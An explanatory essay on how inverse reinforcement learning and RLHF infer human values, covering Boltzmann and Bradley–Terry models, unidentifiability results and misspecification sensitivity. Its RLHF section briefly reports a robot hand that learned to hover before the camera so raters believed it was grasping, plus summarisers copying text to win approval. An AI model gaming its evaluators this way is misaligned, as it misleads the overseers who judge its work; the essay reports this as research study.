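# From inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF: do the problems of inferring human values carry over?

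## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person or animal wants from their behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later method that developers use to train chatbots, instead uses people's judgements of a machine's behaviour. Both methods need an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, and researchers first found problems with that assumption in IRL.

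Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. A program then uses trial and error to search for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible over time. In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Driving is harder because a programmer would have to list everything that matters on the road and then, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

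Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. The algorithm in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) takes a description of the environment (the possible situations, the available actions, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation) and the behaviour of someone acting in it, given either as a complete policy or as demonstrations, which are records of a person doing the task. It returns a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal, meaning that in no situation would another action have brought more reward in the long run. A great many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb and chose the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the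 widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the data do not show that it is the right one.

IRL was still appealing because a reward function is much more useful than a copied policy in situations where nobody watched the person act. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Data also looked plentiful, since any record of human behaviour, from website logs to history books, is a potential source, as Steinhardt and Evans observe in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL. They also note that Stuart Russell had proposed the method for teaching human values to machines much more powerful than people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the problem of aligning a machine's values with ours as a form of IRL in which human and robot both earn reward by the human's reward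 function, which the robot does not know at the start.

The method works well for some purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), identifies Google Maps as the largest published application. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) helps explain such successes. It showed that a learner can come close to an expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, without recovering that function. But a machine meant to serve people's wants better than they do themselves has to get the reward function right, which is harder than matching their performance.

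### The human model

An algorithm needs a human model to infer reward from behaviour. This is an assumption about how what people want relates to what they do. Suppose a shopper buys the more expensive of two identical kettles. If the algorithm assumes that shoppers never make mistakes, it will infer that this shopper likes high prices, but if it assumes that they often overlook things, it can infer almost nothing from the purchase.

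The strictest human model is perfect optimality: people always take the best available action. A single slip then throws off the inference, so most researchers use a softer model, Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. In the form that Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, use for a one-off choice, the probability of option a is

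P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b)),

where R is the reward function and the sum runs over all the options b. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. For decisions that unfold over time, the total reward expected after an action takes the place of R(a).

Suppose a commuter values the train at 3 and the bus at 2. With β = 1, the formula gives a 73 percent probability that the commuter takes the train. With β = 0 the probability is 50 percent, and with β = 5 it is more than 99 percent. If the bus were worth 0 instead of 2, the commuter with β = 1 would take the train 95 percent of the time, because worse mistakes are rarer. IRL uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. An observer who sees the commuter take the train on 73 mornings out of 100 takes the logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, and gets about 1. This is β times the gap in reward,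 so a gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 10 with β = 0.1 fit the observations equally well.

Economists who study sequences of choices arrived at the same formula independently, but Rawat and Rust note that they and IRL researchers interpret its randomness differently. Economists take it to represent things the commuter knew and the observer did not, such as that a friend was on the bus. IRL researchers build it into the policy itself, and some treat it as error, which would make the 27 bus mornings mistakes. Both interpretations give the same probabilities.

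More data averages out random slips but not systematic errors, which lean in one direction. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper, would rather relax, and leaves the work to the last day. They ran IRL on her choices with a Boltzmann-style model, which after six days of waiting gave a very high probability that Alice did not care about the paper. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present, never reached that conclusion from the same record. In one of their more everyday examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes the person has full knowledge infers that they like walks. In another, someone keeps forgetting a password, and the algorithm infers that they want to reset it.

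### Three sources of ambiguity

Some of the ambiguity in IRL is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which behaviour is optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No observation could distinguish these two sets of rewards, but there is no need to distinguish them because the same behaviour is optimal under both.

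A more serious ambiguity comes from watching people in too few situations. A driver seen only in city traffic may brake often out of caution or because the traffic makes it necessary, and an observer who mixes up the two may infer a reward function that fails on a country road. The remedy is to watch the driver in other places too. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can design the environments needs only a few experiments to recover an optimal agent's reward function, up to rescaling. The exception is an agent with no preferences at all, which may behave like any other agent. For agents that follow the softer formula, Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them.

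Both proofs assume that the human model is known. When it is not, the observer also does not know how irrational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) added this third ambiguity to Amin and Singh's list in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. It is a serious problem, and unlimited observation does not remove it.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants. The planner, which includes the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The person's policy π is therefore p(R). The observer in their argument already knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing. The observer only has to split π back into p and R.

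For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. For example, suppose planner p and reward function R produce the policy π, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R also gives π. The same is true of the commuter, because the Boltzmann formula contains β and R only as a product. Someone who prefers the train and has β = 1 takes it on 73 percent of mornings. So does someone who prefers the bus equally strongly and has β = −1, which means they reliably lean towards the worse option.

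Armstrong and Mindermann call three further pairs degenerate. These use the "indifferent" planner pπ, which produces π whatever the reward; the "greedy" planner pg, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward; and the reward function Rπ, which gives 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 otherwise. All the pairs below predict the same behaviour in every situation, but a machine that tries to maximise the reward it has inferred will act differently depending on which pair it inferred.

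| Pair | What it says about the person | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Has the true wants and ordinary human failings | Help |
| (−p, −R) | Wants the opposite and reasons backwards | Work against the person |
| (pπ, 0) | Wants nothing | Anything at all |
| (pg, Rπ) | Wants to do precisely what they do, and never errs | Copy the person, mistakes included |
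| (−pg, −Rπ) | Wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails | Avoid whatever the person would do |

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls when Bob bets with great confidence. She may want the money and be playing well, having worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be calling by mistake because she thinks his confidence means he has a winning hand. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching Alice on another night, when she knows what Bob holds, would settle the question in practice, but they say it would do so only because we already assume a great deal about how people think.

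The usual way to choose among competing explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, by running p on R, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair can be built from π with a few extra lines of code, for instance by wrapping π in a planner that ignores its input. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can get. The reversed pair is only slightly more complex than the true one, because it adds little more than a couple of minus signs. Counting running time as well as program length does not help.

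The weaker part of the argument is the conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a fair account of human bias would need. For example, the account would have to explain why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if someone finds a compact theory of human reasoning, the true pair and its reverse would still be about equally complex, so Occam's razor could not choose between them.

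### Normative assumptions

We guess each other's wants all day and often agree about them, so none of this shows that people's wants are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, which they did not get from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. They write that their result is "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions, combined with the data, might be enough to infer what people want.

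Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is already a normative assumption, because it means that people lean towards what they want. This rules out the backward reasoner. In simple cases, we can work out exactly how much an assumption lets an observer infer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. An observer who assumes only that the viewer's choices become, on average, as good as the best option can learn which option is best, but has no general guarantee of recovering how much the viewer values each one. If the observer instead assumes that the viewer follows the Boltzmann formula, with estimates that approach the truth, then counting how often the viewer picks each option recovers those values too, once β and the scale are fixed.

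The assumption has to be roughly true. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any model of human behavior will ever be free of misspecification, meaning mismatch with how people really behave. They ask whether a small mismatch produces a small or large error in the inferred reward, and cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. They also cite an attempt to learn people's biases from data, which met serious practical difficulties. When Rawat and Rust surveyed the field in 2026, they still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

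### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, had informally reached much the same conclusion. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought this problem was "wide open".

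Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would only imitate that person. To do better than the person, a machine must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair", though it is usually just a bit of random noise added at the end. Training for predictive accuracy cannot produce this model, because it does not reward separating good decisions from bad ones. Christiano also doesn't expect the model of error to be easier to write by hand than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is "really" optimising does not help either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

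Christiano also suspected that cognitive scientists might answer that the question was not well defined. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) comes close to that answer. It treats preferences as products of social experience that keep changing, and objects that methods like IRL break down when someone prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later. The example is not strong, because a reward function can depend on a person's history. The broader claim is harder to rebut. If preferences result from the process that produces behaviour and do not cause that behaviour, there may be no fixed R to recover.

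Christiano saw little difficulty in narrow domains. People drive from one place to another more or less rationally, so a simple model of their errors is enough. Such a model is probably not enough for designing a city or running a company. Asking people what they want leaves the same problem, because the lookup table covers everything a person would do, including every answer they would give to every question. Someone still has to decide which of those answers are mistakes.

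## Learning from comparisons instead of demonstrations

Two years after calling goal inference wide open, Christiano worked on a method that learns from people's comparisons instead of their demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a machine's behaviour and asked which was better. Their complaint about IRL was that it needs demonstrations, not that people are irrational. Some tasks are very hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body nothing like ours. But people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce, as when someone who cannot do a backflip can tell whether somebody else landed one.

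The follow-up paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) adds that people need to know how to do a task to demonstrate it, but not to judge the outcome.

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch and score in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict people's judgements and used it for most of the scoring, so people judged less than 1 percent of the machine's behaviour. Other researchers had already learned rewards from human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks.

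Christiano and colleagues note that their method can be seen as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the human can only state preferences. On this reading, the goal is still to infer a person's reward function, but from stated preferences instead of demonstrations.

### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulated world, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
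2. A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program throws away the pairs marked "can't tell".
3. The reward model, a neural network, learns to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

As the policy improves, it behaves in ways that nobody has judged yet, and people then compare clips of the new behavior. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

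To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. For clips A and B it is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σr̂(A)) / [exp(Σr̂(A)) + exp(Σr̂(B))],

where Σr̂(A) is the total reward that the reward model r̂ gives to all the steps in clip A. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. Chess ratings use the same idea: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

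Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 20.1/22.8, or 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A)].

The sum runs over all the comparisons. μ is 1 for the clip the person chose and 0 for the other, or one half for each if the person called a tie. In our example, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B. If they pick B, training pushes the two totals towards each other.

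### Assumptions about the rater

The plain formula predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is much better. With a gap of 10 between the totals, a person would pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 tries. But real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the prediction in our example from 88 to 84 percent and limits every prediction to at most 95 percent. A single slip on an obvious pair then distorts the reward model less. The 10 percent is assumed rather than measured, and the formula still doesn't account for raters whose mistakes lean in one direction.

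The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward in it, regardless of when that reward comes. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes this as one of two mainstream models of preference. The other is based on regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Suppose a robot arm must keep its tip near a red dot. In one clip, the tip starts on the dot and drifts slightly away. In the other, it starts far off and heads straight for the dot. The first clip contains more reward, but the second shows less regret, and a person could reasonably prefer either.

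If people judge by regret but researchers fit the summed-reward formula, the reward model measures roughly how each action compares with the best one available. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, a policy that maximises this measure is still optimal for the true reward. In this case, a wrong model of how people judge can still produce the right behaviour, although the reward model has not learned the person's reward function.

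The 2017 researchers could also influence how people judged. They told their contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen", consider only what it showed, and ignore how the machine had got into its situation. These instructions encourage people to judge clips as the summed-reward model assumes. The researchers also defined success for each task, for example that a simulated robot should move to the right. Someone who runs IRL on records of ordinary life has no such influence over the behaviour recorded.

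### The cost of human error

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known reward function, which they hid from the machine. Knowing the reward function let them compare human raters with a synthetic rater, a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

Each robot task took 700 human comparisons and each Atari game took 5,500. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The resulting robot policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, but the policies improved substantially on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some.

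The robot tasks took between one and two times as many human comparisons as synthetic ones to reach the same performance. On most Atari games, policies trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as policies trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic comparisons. The researchers suggest that human comparisons were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace, which left some parts of a game with too few judgements. On Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are too confusing to judge. All these figures are rough, because the researchers did only one run per task with human raters, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robot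 tasks.

In two cases human feedback trained the policy better than the hidden reward function did. The researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright, and these preferences taught the robot more effectively than the synthetic rater's did. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for overtaking. Judged by the score, these raters made errors, but the errors helped the policy score more. The researchers could tell helpful errors from harmful ones only because they could check them against the score.

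They had no such check when they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They gave the feedback themselves, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, adds that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and that the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

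One failure occurred even though the rater was synthetic and made no mistakes. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The rater had judged only early play, so the reward model had learned only part of what matters in Pong. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixes this because the rater also sees what the policy does later. The failure resembles the IRL problem of watching a driver only in city traffic, except that here the researchers can keep asking about new situations.

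Demonstrations remained useful alongside comparisons. A comparison carries very little information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people provide only a few hundred bits per hour this way. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a lot of exploration, comparisons alone produced no progress because the machine never did anything worth preferring. Training it on demonstrations first solved this, and across their experiments it typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

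### From clips to answers

Two years later, OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the clips with text. The researchers started with GPT-2, a language model that could already write fluently, and had people choose the best of four continuations of a passage. They used the same formula as before, with four options instead of two. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from the original, partly because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged.

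For a simple aim such as cheerful writing, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and it made no difference whether people gave them all at the start or throughout training. The timing did matter for summaries. On one of the two datasets, people preferred the model trained with continuing feedback 71 percent of the time. With 60,000 comparisons, the summarising models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

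*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) went back to comparing answers in pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method to almost any request a user might type. Demonstrations still came first, with about 40 contractors writing model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from every pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

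The model of the human became simpler when the method moved from robots to language models. Each answer gets one reward for the whole text, so the model no longer sums rewards over time. The loss functions of Ziegler and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues also leave out the 10 percent allowance for random choices, although the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. The contractors also had a harder job than the people who watched robots, because they were judging answers to somebody else's question and had to guess what that person wanted.

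RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's later training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to put into numbers, alongside a newer method that rewards answers a program can check. The book's chapter on reward models still begins with the Bradley–Terry model.

### Approval and values

In 2017 OpenAI wrote that its algorithm "can infer what humans want". Christiano later described the purpose of RLHF more modestly. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to produce actions they rate highly. He contrasts this with trying to formally describe what humans value. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave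 well until it was too late to correct it. But most machine learning researchers at the time thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, and he wanted to show it could be done so that people would start working on the harder problems.

Christiano had explained in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* how this aim differs from that of IRL. If you had to earn an alien's approval, you might watch it, use IRL to work out what it seems to value, and help it get that. But IRL would only be a means to approval, so you wouldn't do something your inferred reward function recommended if you expected the alien to object. A natural objection to this approach is that a machine that seeks approval can never make better decisions than its judge can recognise. Christiano's answer was to give the judge an AI assistant, so that the two together can evaluate more than a person could alone.

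Others also distinguish RLHF from inferring values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that RLHF is not an inverse problem in the IRL sense, because it does not try to explain observed behaviour. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat the reward model as a training target rather than an accurate picture of human values. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

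If approval is the goal, one of the main difficulties of IRL looks much smaller, because nobody has to separate a person's wants from their mistakes. A machine that predicts what the person will approve of can find actions they would never have thought of, whereas predicting what they will do only lets it copy them.

I think this is right about the aim, but the method doesn't fully follow it. Christiano and colleagues treat reward as a hidden cause of people's judgements and train the policy on that reward after allowing for random answers, which already assumes that some judgements are mistakes. The kind of approval also matters. Christiano's original idea was to choose the action a person would rate highest after considering it at length, but the contractors who made the comparisons took a few seconds.

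OpenAI describes a case where raters approved of behavior they would have rejected if they could see it properly. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth and base their approval on what the hand was actually doing.

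## What comparisons settle and what they leave open

Watching someone drive and asking them which of two clips is better look like very different ways to learn what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers both. They treat anything a person does as a choice and describe it with three ingredients:

- a set of options, which are the things the person could have done;
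- a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a piece of robot behaviour, because the reward function r scores only what the robot does;
- a Boltzmann choice among the options, with rationality parameter β.

The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. When a rater compares clips A and B, the set has two members, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

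P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))].

When someone gives a demonstration d, the set contains everything they could have demonstrated:

P(d) = exp(β·r(d)) / Σ exp(β·r(d′)).

In both cases the options are already pieces of behaviour, so ψ leaves them as they are. Only the option set differs.

The off switch is an example of why ψ is needed. Suppose a robot is rolling towards a vase, and its owner can press the switch or do nothing. Both options are the owner's actions, so ψ maps each to a robot behaviour. Pressing the switch maps to "roll this far, then stand still", and doing nothing maps to "carry on as planned". If standing still is worth 0 and breaking the vase is worth −2, an owner with β = 1 presses the switch 88 percent of the time. When the formula is used in reverse to infer values, a press is evidence that the robot's plan was worse than stopping.

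Researchers know which options a person had in a comparison because they showed the person both clips, but they have to guess the options in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference. A demonstration carries more information, though, because the person preferred it to everything else they could have done. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most useful early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later.

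Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the Boltzmann formula. If all we know about a person is how close to the best reward they get on average, the formula gives the most random pattern of choices that fits, which makes it a sensible default when we know nothing else about their errors. But they warn that if the human model is wrong, learning from people might do "more harm than good" and produce a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

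### What comparisons add

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of each kind would determine about the reward if people followed the assumed model exactly and β were known. Boltzmann comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every transition (a situation, an action and the situation that follows) that can occur. Boltzmann demonstrations leave the reward undetermined in two ways.

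One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. Suppose a walker gets 5 extra points for entering a café and loses 5 for leaving it. If we ignore discounting, a walk that passes through the café earns the same total as before, so the bonus changes no decision and no demonstration can reveal it. Comparing clips can reveal it, because a clip may end while the walker is still inside and has the 5 extra points.

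The other freedom arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket wins half the time. One person values winning at 10 and losing at −2, and another values winning at −2 and losing at 10. The ticket is worth 4 on average to both, so they buy it equally often. Asking them to compare a clip of a win with a clip of a loss would tell them apart, because they would prefer opposite clips.

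This matters only if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues found that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless when a machine only needs the best policy for the environment the data came from. But if the chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the ticket is worth 8.8 to the first person and −0.8 to the second, and a machine with the wrong reward function would stop buying it. Skalse and colleagues also proved that when a new environment works differently from the old one, demonstrations may put no limit on the expected reward under the learned function. Comparisons therefore have a real advantage, because transfer to new situations was one of the main reasons for inferring a reward function.

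The advantage depends on which comparisons people make. The theorem about fragments allows clips of any length, even a single step compared with no behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that when both clips have the same length, a constant added to the reward of every step cancels out. In a task where a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to the reward of every step makes it gain 1 point per step, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) dealt with this by adding 50 pairs with artificial labels to each set of human judgements. The problem does not arise for a chatbot that gets one reward per answer, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change which answer is best.

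Two later papers extend this kind of analysis. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) analyzes demonstrations and comparisons together as data that leave a set of equally plausible reward functions, and proposes a robust way to handle that set. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) examines which reward functions produce the same comparisons when there are several objectives, and what a learner can guarantee despite this ambiguity.

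### The information in errors

In these proofs, comparisons reveal the size of reward gaps because raters are assumed to make mistakes exactly as the formula predicts. If we know β, we can calculate the gap in reward between clips A and B from how often a rater picks A over B. A rater who never errs picks A every time whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, so those choices reveal only which clip has the higher reward.

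An ordering of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions when their outcomes are uncertain. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action brings 0, while a gamble brings either a prize or a loss of 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free rater who judges outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so no number of such judgements can show whether to gamble.

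Comparisons from a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 would eventually settle the question, but it would take a great many of them. This rater prefers the safe result to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. Real people press the wrong key much more often, and these mistakes would hide the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on infinite data.

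Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need perfect estimates of how good each option is, which makes this model of noisy choice a poor description of people with limited powers of reasoning. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a "useful approximation" that often works well. That is reasonable for predicting which answer people will pick, but it is weaker support for treating the learned numbers as measurements of how much better one answer is than another.

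### Four explanations of one percentage

Suppose raters choose answer A, the longer one, over answer B 73 percent of the time. None of the papers discussed here works through this case, but it needs only the Bradley–Terry formula. The log odds of choosing A are about 1, and the reward gap we infer from them depends on what we assume about the raters.

| Assumption about the raters | Inferred reward of A minus reward of B | Better answer |
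|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | +1 | A |
| β = 2 | +0.5 | A |
| β = −1 | −1 | B |
| β = 1, with a bias of 1.5 towards A's length | −0.5 | B |

In the last row, the raters' wants contribute −0.5 and the bias contributes +1.5, again totalling 1. Collecting more judgements would measure the 73 percent more precisely, but it would not show which row is true. Comparing other pairs of answers would not help either, because raters who want length and raters who are misled by it to the same degree make the same choices on every pair. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem for observed behaviour, and it also applies to comparisons.

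Developers ask raters to pick the better answer, whereas nobody asks a passer-by to act out their preferences. This difference is a good reply to the problem in the third row, because people who understand the question and have agreed to choose the better answer will tend to do so. A positive β is therefore a reasonable assumption.

If β is the same for every comparison, getting it wrong only rescales the rewards, so the choice between β = 1 and β = 2 matters less. The scale still matters when developers weigh the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

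The reply does not help with the fourth row. A rater who takes length for thoroughness is sincerely trying to pick the better answer, so asking for the better answer brings out the bias. To remove it, someone has to decide that the preference for length is a mistake and not part of what people want.

### The cost of a wrong human model

How much damage does a slightly wrong human model do? The main mathematical results concern demonstrations, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

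Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a worst case. When actions are continuous, then for any data set and any assumed human model, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. They construct this person by distorting the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Real biases are unlikely to fall on exactly those actions.

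Hong and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the mismatch between the assumed model and the person's real behaviour, so halving the mismatch halves the bound. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

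Their experiments agree with the reassuring result. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred landing position shrank as the researchers moved from assuming a model of near-perfect play towards assuming one trained to imitate these players.

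Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Multiplying a reward function by a hundred can move it far from the original numerically without changing the incentives it creates, while two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close but create opposite incentives. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, no continuous model of human behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a roughly correct reward function when behaviour departs even slightly from the model.

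Both results can hold for a commuter who barely prefers the train, taking it on 50.1 percent of mornings. A slight flaw in the model is enough to make the bus look better. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error because the two rewards are nearly equal, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error because the preference has flipped. Hong and colleagues' view seems right in this case, since the commuter hardly cares which one they take.

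Another of Skalse and Abate's results is harder to dismiss. It concerns the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards. The café bonus from earlier cancels out only if the observer uses the right rate. If the observer uses 0.98 instead of 0.99, about 10 points of a 1,000-point bonus don't cancel, and the mathematics allows bonuses of any size. An arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate can therefore make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Small mistakes about how the environment works can do the same, though a wrong β does not have this effect. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid these results, provided the true one remains.

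Neither paper proves anything about comparisons, but we can work out the effect of a bias on a single pair. A bias of b in the log odds shifts the inferred gap by b/β, so the error is proportional to the bias, much as in Hong and colleagues' bound. But if the shift is larger than the true gap and in the opposite direction, the inferred order of the two answers reverses, as in the fourth row of the table. When a chatbot gets a single reward for a whole answer, there is no discount rate to get wrong.

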